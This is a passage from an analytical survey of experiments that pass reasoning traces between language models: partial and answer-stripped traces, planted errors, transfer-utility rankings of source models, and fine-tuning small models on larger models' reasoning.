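On MMLU-Pro, the receiving models scored differently before seeing any of the trace, and their ranking stayed much the same until near the end. Many of these questions depend on knowing a fact, and a model that knows it doesn't need the trace. Some of the 64.4% must also be luck, because a model that guesses among ten options at each cut will sometimes be right early. Cheng and colleagues give no figure for MMLU-Pro in the second condition, since they could not separate the trace's help from what the model already knew.

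ZebraLogic answers have many parts, which appear gradually in the trace. When a model had to answer at once, it first got the whole grid right after an average of 82.8% of the correct entries had appeared, compared with 37.7% when it could continue reasoning. A partial answer can leave the model little to work out. In the example of the five books on the shelf, when the trace has reached "white, brown, orange, green, gray", the conclusion that the third book is orange is still missing, but a model can find it by counting along the list.

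The leakage check in the AIME measurement looks for the correct number anywhere in the trace. If the answer is 25 and the source model happens to use 25 in an early step, the check dates the leak too early. This error makes forced answers look more like copying than they are. It also makes continued reasoning look less independent than it is, so it can't explain the 88.1%.

The other feature has the opposite effect. Only the first success counts, even if the model gets the problem wrong again at the next cut, so a problem that a model solves occasionally has many chances to count as an early success. Each result is a majority vote over five attempts, which reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it. The 88.1% may also include problems that the receiving model could solve without any trace.

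### What a partial trace adds

To exclude those problems, Cheng and colleagues picked out the cases in which a model failed without the trace but succeeded with a part of it that didn't yet contain the answer. On AIME there were 494 such cases, about 46% of the 1,080 attempts made by the twelve pairs of models. Adding the 34% that the receiving models average on their own gives 80%, slightly more than the source models' average of 77%. Because the models had repeated chances, 80% overstates how well they would do at any single cut. Still, models that could continue reasoning made most of their gain without seeing the answer.

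Another model sorted the 494 partial traces by the kind of help they gave. Of these, 235 gave an approach, such as a way to set up the problem, and 234 gave concrete progress, such as an equation already derived. The other 25 were mixed or unclear. Hand labels matched the model's in 42 of 50 cases checked, so the even split is approximate.

For example, a partial trace from GPT-OSS-20B gives an approach to a problem about a game. Two players take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a pile, and the question is when the second player can force a win. The trace states that a position is losing when both positions a player can move to are winning for the opponent. The receiving model still has to work out from small cases that piles of 0, 2, 5 and 7 tokens are losing, then continue the pattern.

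In the other kind, the source model has already solved more of the problem. One problem is to count the triples of whole numbers that add up to 300 and satisfy a long condition. The trace reduces the condition to 100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000. The remaining steps are to notice that this holds only if one of the three numbers is 100, and then to count the triples.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, got a similar result at Apple with a larger difference between the models. They gave Qwen3-0.6B the beginnings of reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B and let it finish. Its accuracy on AIME rose quickly, and the first 20% of the trace gave a clear gain. Traces from GPT-OSS-20B also helped, though less than those from its own family. *CoT-X* (2025) compared eight DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models and also found that pairs from the same family did better.

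Bachmann and colleagues attribute the gain to insights, which are single steps that make the rest of a problem easy. Their example is a 1989 AIME problem that asks for the square root of (31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1). It looks like a long calculation until someone points out that n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)². With n = 28, the answer is 784 + 84 + 1 = 869.

Their other measurements complicate this explanation. They estimated how likely a model is to finish correctly from each point in a trace by letting it continue 128 times. One problem asks for the walking speed of a woman who covers 9 kilometers at different speeds, and for the length of her stop at a coffee shop. A small Qwen2.5 model's chance of finishing correctly rose little after the trace had set up the two equations and found the speed. It rose much more after the next part, which only puts the speed back into an equation to get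 the length of the stop. So a trace may help a small model by doing arithmetic that a person would find trivial.

Bachmann and colleagues did not separate partial traces that already contained the answer from those that did not. Reasoning models sometimes find the answer early and then spend a long time checking it, so some of the gain may come from copying the answer.

### Traces with the answer removed

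Another way to rule out copying is to delete the answer from the reasoning and pass on the rest. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) used OpenAI's o4-mini to remove every sentence that stated a final answer or result and keep the others word for word. They ran 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, in which a model calculates a clinical value from a patient's notes. Five reasoning models served as both sources and receivers of the reasoning.

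The table shows each model's accuracy with no trace, with its own trace, and with traces from the strongest and weakest models in the group. Answers are removed from the traces except in the column marked otherwise.

| Receiving model | No trace | Own trace | QwQ-32B's trace | QwQ-32B's trace, answer left in | 1.5B model's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 1.5B | 10% | 14% | 34% | 41% | 14% |
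| OpenThinker-7B | 18% | 24% | 37% | 40% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45% | 43% | 39% | 40% | 24% |
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 38% | 38% | 41% | 30% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 38% | 41% | 37% | 41% | 34% |

With the answer left in the trace, all five models scored 40% or 41%, the same as QwQ-32B with its own unedited trace. Copying the answer would produce such similar scores, because the receiving model's ability would no longer matter.

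With the stated answer removed from the trace, the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 14% to 34%. This 20-point gain is more than three standard errors, so it is probably real even with only 100 questions. The further rise to 41% with the answer left in is about one standard error and could be noise. The 7-billion-parameter model did best with a trace from GPT-OSS-20B, scoring 44% without the stated answer, compared with 24% with its own trace. That is about the same as the 43% GPT-OSS-20B scored itself.

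Removing the sentence that states the answer doesn't always hide it, though, because the remaining calculation can reveal the result. If the last remaining line is a subtraction, the small model may only have to do the subtraction. The rise from 14% to 34% is therefore good evidence that a stated answer isn't necessary, but weaker evidence that the small model did much reasoning.

The last column shows how a weak trace affects stronger models. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 43% to 24% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model's trace. It scored 45% with no reasoning. With the answers left in the trace, it fell slightly further, to 21%.

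Shared traces also made the models agree more often, whether or not they were right. Two models gave the same answer 25% of the time in the baseline and up to 66% of the time when they worked from the same trace. No model scored above 46% with any shared trace, so where agreement reached 66%, the two models must have given the same wrong answer on at least a fifth of the questions.

### How small models treat the last line

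Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested whether a model follows the steps of a solution or the answer at the end. Garcia took GSM8K solutions that were correct in every step and changed only the final sentence, so that it stated a wrong answer.

Models with 7 billion parameters from several families then scored zero or close to it. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong number in 63% to 100% of their answers. Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, did so in 30%, and Qwen2.5-32B in 1%. A model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces was no more resistant than others of its size.

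In a second test, Garcia put errors into the last third of each solution, which lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on 300 problems by 76 points. When Garcia first deleted the sentence that stated the answer, errors in the same third lowered its accuracy by only 4 points, from 96% to 92%.

Garcia's small models evidently relied mainly on the last line of a finished solution, even when the steps above it led to a different answer. The large model may have avoided this error only because grade-school problems are easy enough for it to detect a wrong last line. On problems near the limit of its ability, it might follow a wrong answer too.

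### Four source models and seven receiving models

*Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026) paired four source models with seven receiving models of 2 to 70 billion parameters. Each source model wrote one reasoning trace per question, and all seven receiving models got that trace. The tests were GSM8K, SVAMP (simpler arithmetic word problems), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA.

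They measured agreement, repair rate and harm rate, which they call verifiability, correctability and deceptiveness. Agreement is how often the receiving model's answer matches the source model's. The repair rate is the share of the receiving model's own errors that a correct trace fixes. The harm rate is the share of its own correct answers that it gives up when the trace contains a planted error. They calculated the repair and harm rates using only questions that all four source models answered correctly.

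| Measure | GSM8K | SVAMP | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 96.6% | 96.0% | 81.9% | 80.5% |
| Errors repaired | 73.2% | 73.4% | 64.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct answers overturned | 49.2% | 40.4% | 27.9% | 29.9% |

Gains depended mostly on which model received the reasoning. On GSM8K, the repair rate ranged from 49% to 99% across the seven receiving models, but only from 67% to 73% across the four source models. The receiving model's size didn't predict its repair rate well. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters repaired 81% of its errors, while Falcon 3 with 10 billion repaired 49%. Results were similar on 250 new questions written in the style of each test, so the gains don't come from the models having seen the questions in training.

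It is harder to establish whether the receiving models could copy the answers. Aggarwal and colleagues prompted the source models to end with the final answer after a fixed marker, and they don't describe removing that line before passing the trace on. Even without that line, the last step of an arithmetic trace usually contains the answer. In their prompt's example, about a girl who has 5 apples and buys 2 more, the third step is "5 + 2 = 7".

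Falcon 3's results on GSM8K show that the figures for agreement and repair also can't both come from the same text. The model failed 688 of the 833 selected questions by itself and repaired 49% of those failures. That leaves about 350 questions on which it was wrong although the trace was right, so it disagreed with the source model on each of them. But its agreement rate was 97% on the full set of 1,319 questions, which allows only about 40 disagreements. The traces may have included the answer line in the agreement test but not in the repair test, but the paper doesn't explain the mismatch. The 96.6% is therefore weak evidence that receiving models follow the reasoning.

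The repair rates have a different problem, because the receiving models scored very low on their own. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters correctly answered only 304 of the 833 GSM8K questions that the 8-billion-parameter version had solved as a source model. The most likely reason is that the source models wrote out steps and the receiving models had to answer immediately. If so, a repair shows that written steps are better than none, which Wei and colleagues had shown in 2022, but is little evidence of whether a stronger model's text is better than the receiving model's own.

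Some repairs may only correct the format of an answer. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 answered 50 of 757 four-option science questions correctly by itself (7%), while guessing would give 25%. With a reasoning trace, it corrected 95% of its errors. A score so far below chance suggests that its unaided answers were in the wrong format and that the trace mainly fixed that.

### When the trace is wrong

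In the harm-rate test, each source model rewrote its own correct trace to include one subtle but fatal error, keeping the same length and tone but leaving out the final answer. Although the receiving model had no wrong answer to copy, on GSM8K it got wrong about half of the problems it had solved correctly alone.

Here the source model mattered most:

| Source model of the altered trace | GSM8K | SVAMP | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
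|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 77% | 72% | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40% | 40% | 24% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 28% | 28% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 15% | 14% | 11% | 17% |

DeepSeek-R1's low figures don't mean that its errors were easier to notice. It often declined to alter its trace and returned a correct one.

Larger receiving models didn't reliably keep more of their correct answers. On GSM8K, Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters lost 27% of its correct answers and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion lost 36%. The weakest models had few correct answers to lose. Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters had only 40, so its 54% loss is a rough estimate.

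These rates probably overstate the harm that a natural mistake would do. The receiving model followed flawed methods partly because the prompt told it to use the logic provided. Some of the harm may also have come from confusing text. Two people and a language model judged 1,000 of the altered traces and agreed on 925, of which they found about a quarter incoherent.

Planted errors do much less damage on easy problems when the model can keep reasoning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed one step in a model's own correct trace, removed everything after it and had the model continue. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (an older test of academic knowledge) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. The traces came from the same model, so the experiment doesn't test passing reasoning from one model to another,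 but it suggests that the harm depends on whether the model could solve the problem without the damaged step.

The kind of error had little effect on whether the model reached the right answer. A wrong number led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of trials on the multi-step arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, about 16 times as often as on GSM8K, where the model usually reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

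The risk from a mistake in a trace is therefore greatest where the trace would be most useful, because a model that needs the trace has little to check it against. A model that can solve the problem alone will often ignore the mistake. GPT-OSS-20B's drop in accuracy on the medical calculations shows that even a fairly strong model can be misled this way.

### Stopping the source model early

A higher score with a same-problem trace can mean that the receiving model copied the answer, that it continued from a partial solution, or that it could already solve the problem. If it copied, the user gained nothing, because the source model had already produced the answer. If it could already solve the problem, the source model was unnecessary. Passing on a trace is worth the trouble only when the receiving model can finish what the source model started, and when somebody knows at what point to hand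 over. (Problems that even a good partial trace doesn't bring within reach are a separate matter.)

Cheng and colleagues tested a rule for choosing that point without knowing the right answer. Several receiving models read the trace as it grows, and the source model stops when they all give the same answer. The next table shows the results for models that could continue reasoning. The change in accuracy is relative to the source model's own score.

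| Rule | AIME: share of trace used | AIME: change in accuracy | MMLU-Pro: share of trace used | MMLU-Pro: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models agree once | 41% | −9.7 points | 57% | −8.0 points |
| Two models agree at two cuts in a row | 65% | −3.0 points | 41% | −3.0 points |
| Four models agree once | 60% | −3.3 points | 53% | −2.0 points |
| Four models agree at two cuts in a row | 74% | −0.7 points | 56% | −0.7 points |

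With the strictest rule, the source model could leave out about a quarter of its reasoning on AIME and almost half on MMLU-Pro with little loss of accuracy. On ZebraLogic, the same rule still used 89% of the trace. One of the MMLU-Pro figures looks odd, because requiring two models to agree twice should not stop the reasoning earlier than requiring them to agree once.

When the models had to answer immediately, agreement on AIME was mostly a sign that the answer had leaked. With four models, 91.7% of the agreements that lasted two cuts came after the leak, compared with 66.9% of those at a single cut. Early on, the models often agreed on a wrong answer that changed at the next cut.

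The savings cover only the source model's text. At every cut, each receiving model also writes five continuations, and with source models of 4 billion parameters that would take more compute than letting the source model finish. The rule could save compute overall with a much larger source model, but Cheng and colleagues only simulated it on traces that were already complete.

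## Hard problems, and which strong models write usable reasoning

A partial trace is most valuable on a problem that the receiving model can't solve alone. An average score on a whole test makes this hard to judge, because the test also includes many problems the model would have solved anyway. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) therefore kept only the problems that a model almost always failed.

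### The guidability test

Fifteen open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters each tried 1,507 mathematics problems eight times. The problems came from five collections, including AIME and a sample of MATH. For each model, Li and Goyal kept the problems it solved at most once. The five best models had too few such problems, so ten models remained.

Three stronger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, acted as guides and wrote traces for these problems. The receiving model got the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a trace as the beginning of its own reasoning and continued from there. It wrote nothing before receiving the trace, because an early mistake of its own could have steered it wrong. Li and Goyal call the share of problems it then solved its *guidability*, and their main scores are averages over the four portions.

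In the table, the shared set contains the problems that all ten models failed, and the own set contains every problem that row's model failed. The last column shows how often the guiding text for the own set already included the right answer. DeepSeek fine-tuned the models whose names start with R1 on R1's traces.

| Receiving model | Shared set | Own set | Answer already in the text (own set) |
|---|---|---|---|
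| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 3.0% | 28.4% | 25.6% |
| DeepMath-1.5B | 3.4% | 27.1% | 22.9% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 4.1% | 29.8% | 23.3% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 5.7% | 32.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.1% | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 8.7% | 35.0% | 21.8% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 6.0% | 19.7% | 12.1% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 9.1% | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| LIMO-32B | 8.8% | 21.5% | 10.2% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 9.2% | 22.5% | 11.2% |

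No model solved more than 9.2% of the shared problems. Longer portions of a trace helped somewhat. R1-Qwen-32B, the best of the ten, solved 4.1% with the first fifth and 14.2% with four fifths.

Whether a model had learned from a guide's traces in training made no clear difference to how much the guide helped. Qwen3-1.7B had learned from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, yet it solved 25.6% of its own set of problems with the larger Qwen3's traces and 33.4% with DeepSeek-R1's. R1 was the best guide for seven of the ten models, though the comparison is rough because each guide covered a different selection of problems.

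Another model's writing style doesn't seem to be the obstacle. When a model had to continue from a guide's partial trace, it still solved at least 98% of the problems it had solved in all eight tries on its own.

Across the ten models, 18.6% of the guiding texts already contained the answer, but the models sometimes kept reasoning and ended with a different one. When R1-Qwen-1.5B got 80% of a trace, the text contained the answer 46.2% of the time, but the model solved only 43.0% of the problems, so it must have missed some whose answers it had been given.

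The own-set scores also include some luck. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each try has about a 50% chance of solving it at most once in eight tries. The problem then passes the selection, and the model may solve it on the next try without help.

### The same test on code

Scores were higher on 1,762 programming problems. On the shared set, seven models averaged between 20.9% and 47.3%, with Qwen3-1.7B the highest.

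To see how much of this came from reasoning, Li and Goyal closed the model's reasoning directly after the guide's text, so it had to answer at once. On their own sets, the models reached between 71% and 99% of the scores they got when they could continue. Li and Goyal conclude that the guiding text mostly contained the answer already and that the models couldn't really continue from it.

The second half of that conclusion is too strong. They write that forced answers matched or beat continued ones for most models when given larger portions of a trace, but their figures show this for three of the seven models at 80% and for none at 60%. With the first fifth of a trace, OpenThinker3-1.5B solved 10.4% of its set when it had to answer at once and 29.4% when it could continue. A correct immediate answer also doesn't prove that the trace contained the finished program, since a model can sometimes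 write a short program from a plan.

### Why partial traces helped more in other tests

These results seem to conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, whose receiving models scored within a point of the source model on AIME when given complete traces and often succeeded with partial ones. Both experiments included Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Llama-8B among the receiving models, so the difference comes mainly from the experimental design.

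Cheng and colleagues' score for complete traces covers every problem in the test, and their models could copy the answer from the trace. Li and Goyal never gave more than 80% of a trace. At 80%, the answer had appeared in only 22% to 46% of the guiding texts across the ten models, so the models usually had to finish the problem themselves.

The choice of problems matters even for partial traces. In 494 of Cheng and colleagues' AIME cases, a model that had failed alone succeeded when given part of a trace that did not yet contain the answer. If they judged "failed alone" by the same vote over five attempts as their other results, and the right answer needed three votes, a model that solves a problem 40% of the time would fail 68% of the time. The same problem would pass Li and Goyal's selection only 11% of the time. So some of the 494 cases probably involve problems that the receiving model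 could nearly solve alone.

A model that succeeds with only one of four portions gets full credit in Cheng and colleagues' count but a quarter of the credit in Li and Goyal's average.

The last difference is which models could solve the problems. Two of Cheng and colleagues' source models were small, and a problem that a small model can solve is usually not far beyond a slightly smaller one. Li and Goyal's guides had 32 billion parameters or more, and the shared set contains only problems that all ten receiving models failed to solve, including two with 32 billion parameters.

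Li and Goyal's figures show how much this matters. Every score on the shared set, at every portion, fits a whole number out of 345, which is presumably the number of traces for those problems. R1-Qwen-1.5B's own set had 914 traces. If the 345 are among them, the model solved about 10 of the 345, or 3%, and about 249 of the other 569, or 44%. Those 569 traces are for problems that at least one of the other nine models could solve at least twice in eight tries. Some of the 44% comes from copying and some from luck, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

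Bachmann and colleagues saw a clear gain from the first 20% of a trace, and they report that their receiving models answered problems they had not solved before. But they measured accuracy on the whole test, not separately on the problems the models had failed. For two of the receiving models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, the text came from the clean summary that the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 writes after it finishes reasoning. A fifth of such a summary probably contains more of the solution than a fifth of a raw trace, which may be spent on restating the problem and trying approaches that fail.

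Partial traces therefore seem to help mostly with problems that are slightly too hard for the receiving model to solve alone. On harder problems, it often needs so much of the trace that the source model has already solved nearly all of the problem.

### Transfer utility

Li and Goyal's three guides produced similar results, but all three are strong reasoning models that write at length. Other strong models write much less, and a small model may find their traces harder to continue. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) compared 12 open reasoning models as sources of traces. They collected 84,396 traces, one from each model for every problem in three tests: 5,000 problems from MATH, 448 from GPQA and 1,585 logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

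The traces went to two small models that were not reasoning models, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.2 (1 billion). Without help, each solved about 21% of the MATH problems and did no better than guessing on the LSAT puzzles. Each model got the first three sentences of a trace, then the first six, then the first nine, and so on to the end. Each time, it could write up to 1,024 more tokens before answering. The main results include only the roughly 63,500 traces that ended in the right answer.

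*Transfer utility* is the small model's accuracy averaged over all portions of the trace. As an invented example, suppose that a small model reads the first quarter, the first half, the first three quarters and all of each trace. With traces from source model A, it solves 20%, 20%, 30% and 90% of the problems. With traces from source model B, it solves 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Then:

- A's transfer utility is (20 + 20 + 30 + 90) / 4 = 40%.
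- B's transfer utility is (30 + 50 + 70 + 90) / 4 = 60%.

Comparing only complete traces would give a tie at 90%. Transfer utility is higher for B because its traces are already useful halfway through. Roytburg and colleagues used 50 portions of each trace, in steps of 2%, and averaged the two small models' results.

### Which source models did best

The table lists the source models from most to least accurate. Accuracy is the average over the three tests, and the rank column orders the models by transfer utility over all three.

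| Source model | Accuracy | Rank in transfer utility | MATH | GPQA | LSAT | Average trace on MATH, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 34.7% | 50.3% | 44.1% | 581 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 35.9% | 50.9% | 44.0% | 748 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 60.0% | 67.1% | 56.5% | 2,164 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 54.9% | 63.3% | 52.6% | 3,456 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 68% | 10 | 40.6% | 47.3% | 41.9% | 1,318 |
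| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 41.6% | 52.7% | 49.1% | 2,092 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 34.2% | 50.5% | 40.6% | 684 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 57.7% | 67.4% | 55.9% | 4,471 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 43.0% | 56.0% | 44.9% | 2,377 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 8 | 40.1% | 47.4% | 44.6% | 610 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 52.8% | 54.4% | 50.3% | 1,311 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 7 | 39.1% | 50.1% | 46.0% | 593 |

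GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked eleventh in transfer utility. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in transfer utility, so stronger models don't always write less usable traces.

Roytburg and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility across 36 pairs of a model and a test. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Much of the negative correlation seems to come from differences between the tests. On MATH, the source models averaged 83% accuracy and 45% transfer utility. On GPQA, they averaged 50% and 55%, partly because a small model can guess among GPQA's four options but not on MATH. Such differences produce a negative correlation even if accuracy and transfer utility are unrelated within each test.

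The correlation between the scores in the table and the accuracies that Roytburg and colleagues list is about −0.25 within MATH, −0.13 within GPQA and −0.06 within LSAT. With only 12 models, none of these is distinguishable from zero.

Even these weak correlations may be too negative. The formula for transfer utility averages over each source model's own correct traces, although the description of the setup mentions only problems that all the source models solved. If the scores were calculated with the formula as written, weaker source models are scored on easier problems, which raises their transfer utility.

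QwQ-32B's score is the most suspicious. It solved 40% of the MATH problems in this test, but 97.9% of a 500-problem MATH sample in Li and Goyal's test. The limit of 8,192 tokens per trace or trouble reading the model's answers could explain the low score, but a lack of ability can't. Its correct traces may be mostly for easy problems, and it ranks fourth in transfer utility.

### Long traces and compact ones

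Trace length predicts transfer utility better than accuracy does, with a correlation of 0.68 over the 36 pairs and 0.83 on MATH alone. One reason may be that shorter traces leave out steps, which the small model then has to supply. Half of Kimi-K2-Thinking's average MATH trace is over 1,000 tokens, while half of GPT-OSS-120B's is about 290.

To check whether length alone explains the ranking of source models, Roytburg and colleagues subtracted the part of each score that length predicts and ranked the models again. The new ranking agreed fairly well with the original over all 36 pairs (0.73) and on the LSAT puzzles (0.80), but much less on MATH (0.41) and GPQA (0.44). Length therefore accounts for a large part of the ranking in mathematics and science, but not all of it. On GPQA, for example, Qwen3-4B's traces were more than five times as long as Gemma 3 12B's, but its transfer utility was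 only 2.6 points higher.

Compact reasoning is also harder for weak models to use when it comes from a newer model. On competition mathematics, *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that strong receiving models got nearly the full benefit of GPT-6 Astra's very short traces, while weaker ones got only part of it.

### Removing the portions that contain the answer

A source model can also score well by stating the answer early, because the small model can copy it from every later portion. Roytburg and colleagues built detectors to find where the right answer first appears in a trace. It typically appeared 87% to 89% of the way through, but in 10% to 16% of traces it appeared before the halfway point.

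They then recalculated transfer utility using only the portions before the answer appeared. The new rankings were mostly similar to the old ones, with correlations of 0.87 on MATH, 0.61 on GPQA and 0.92 on LSAT. Kimi-K2-Thinking's rank changed the most. The next table shows transfer utility for all portions and for only the answer-free ones, with each model's rank among the 12 in parentheses.

| Source model | MATH, all | MATH, answer-free | GPQA, all | GPQA, answer-free | LSAT, all | LSAT, answer-free |
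|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 60.0% (1) | 43.1% (6) | 67.1% (2) | 45.4% (9) | 56.5% (1) | 45.6% (4) |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 57.7% (2) | 58.0% (1) | 67.4% (1) | 66.0% (1) | 55.9% (2) | 49.6% (1) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.9% (3) | 50.7% (3) | 63.3% (3) | 58.8% (2) | 52.6% (3) | 48.3% (2) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34.7% (11) | 29.9% (12) | 50.3% (9) | 44.1% (12) | 44.1% (9) | 40.6% (8) |

Much of Kimi-K2-Thinking's lead therefore came from stating the answer early, so it is a weaker counterexample to the rule than its first place suggests. DeepSeek-R1 is a better counterexample because it has the same accuracy as Kimi-K2-Thinking and stays in the top three on every test. Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B ranks only eighth in accuracy but comes first on all three tests without the answers.

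In a check against hand labels, the MATH detector found 74% of the sentences that stated the answer and the LSAT detector found 71%, so the answer-free scores probably still reflect some copying.

### Other receiving models and wrong traces

The ranking of source models changed little when stronger models received the traces. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters solves many more MATH problems without traces than the two small models, but on a sample of 151 problems the source ranking based on its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with Phi-3-Mini's. The correlation was lower (0.74) for the reasoning model Qwen3-4B. The choice of source also mattered less for Qwen3-4B, whose scores with the best and worst sources were 16 points apart, compared with 26 points for Phi-3-Mini.

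Source models from the same family as the receiving model also had a small advantage. When Qwen2.5-14B was the receiving model, the four source models built on Qwen rose by an average of two places on MATH, one on GPQA and half a place on LSAT.

Roytburg and colleagues also gave the small models traces that ended in a wrong answer. Transfer utility fell by 33 points on average, and on MATH Phi-3-Mini scored 18.5%, slightly below the 21.4% it got alone. The source models ranked in a similar order as with correct traces, with correlations of 0.78 on MATH, 0.81 on GPQA and 0.64 on LSAT. Part of the drop comes from problem difficulty, because the source models tend to fail on harder problems, which the small models would also fail more often. QwQ-32B's wrong traces ranked first on MATH, possibly because it failed so many problems in this test that some were easy.

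## Fine-tuning a smaller model on a larger model's reasoning

Fine-tuning on traces has a lasting effect, unlike reasoning placed in a prompt, so it suits a small model that will answer one kind of question thousands of times. But it can also damage abilities the model already had, a risk that prompting doesn't carry.

### How the training works

A filter first removes the source model's traces that end in a wrong answer, and the receiving model trains on the rest. As in its original training, it learns to predict the next token. Each token in a trace adds −log P to a total called the loss, where P is the probability the receiving model gave that token, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. A token given 90% probability adds 0.11, and one given 10% adds 2.30. Most of the adjustment therefore comes from places where the source model's text differs from what the receiving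 model would have written.

The filter checks only the final answer, so it keeps traces that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. This matters most on multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses are common.

### Two papers from December 2022

Human-written reasoning steps for training are expensive to collect. In December 2022, Ho and colleagues and, separately, Magister and colleagues posted papers in which a large model wrote the steps instead. Both papers appeared at the same computational linguistics conference in July 2023.

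Ho and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller GPT-3 models, with 0.3, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, on reasoning written by text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. They used 12 tasks and, for comparison, also trained the small models on answers without reasoning. The table shows seven of the tasks for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. For the last column, text-davinci-002 wrote 64 different reasoning traces per question for MultiArith (arithmetic word problems) and 8 for the other tasks.

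| Task | Source model | Small model, "think step by step" | Trained on answers | Trained on one trace per question | Trained on several traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.3% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 6.8% | – |
| MultiArith | 78.9% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 33.3% | 53.3% |
| Date Understanding | 73.9% | 15.3% | 14.4% | 60.4% | 83.8% |
| Last letters of a name | 56.0% | 0% | 32.7% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects (3) | 50.2% | 31.1% | 33.8% | 64.4% | 73.3% |
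| CommonsenseQA | 61.8% | 20.0% | 76.2% | 56.8% | – |
| StrategyQA | 53.6% | 51.1% | 65.2% | 55.0% | 58.2% |

The gains were large on tasks with a short, regular procedure, and the small model outperformed the larger one on three of them. Training on the traces gave almost no gain on GSM8K. On CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, which test everyday knowledge, the small model did much better when trained on answers alone. These questions often depend on one fact, so writing out steps may only give a small model more chances to go wrong.

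Magister and colleagues used larger receiving models and got better results on GSM8K. Their main source was the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, and their main receiving model was T5 XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. Showing PaLM the right answer before it wrote each trace raised the share of training problems with usable traces from 60.0% to 79.4%. In the traces they inspected, this hint had mostly led PaLM to correct a wrong step or add a missing one, rather than attach the right answer to bad reasoning.

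T5 XXL solved 8.1% of the GSM8K test problems after training on answers alone, 18.4% after training on GPT-3's traces, and 22.0% after training on PaLM's traces. When a calculator redid the arithmetic in the model's answers, the score with PaLM's traces rose to 38.2%. So the model had learned to set up many problems that it then calculated wrongly, and training on traces did little to fix its arithmetic.

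The gains again depended on the task. On StrategyQA, the score slipped from 68.1% to 67.2% with PaLM's traces. (The text of the paper reports a rise to 72.0%, but according to its table that score belongs to the reasoning supplied with the dataset.)

They also tested whether a trained model could handle longer problems than it had seen. In one task, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people had each flipped it or left it alone. The training examples involved two people. With three people, the model scored 86.7% after training on traces and 13.1% after training on answers. With four people, training on traces brought no benefit, scoring 70.5% against 73.8% for training on answers. Both versions scored zero on joining the last letters of longer names.

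### The swap puzzle with three objects

Ho and colleagues tested the three-object version of Tracking Shuffled Objects, where guessing scores 33.3%. They had 525 puzzles for training and 225 for testing. The source model solved 50.2% of the test puzzles.

| Receiving model | Trained on answers | Trained on one trace per puzzle | Trained on eight traces per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion parameters | 32.4% | 49.3% | 61.8% |
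| 1.3 billion | 30.2% | 52.4% | 72.0% |
| 6.7 billion | 33.8% | 64.4% | 73.3% |

All three models performed at chance after training on answers, but even the smallest reached the source model's level after training on reasoning traces. With only one trace per puzzle, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 14 points higher than the source model, a gap of about three standard errors.

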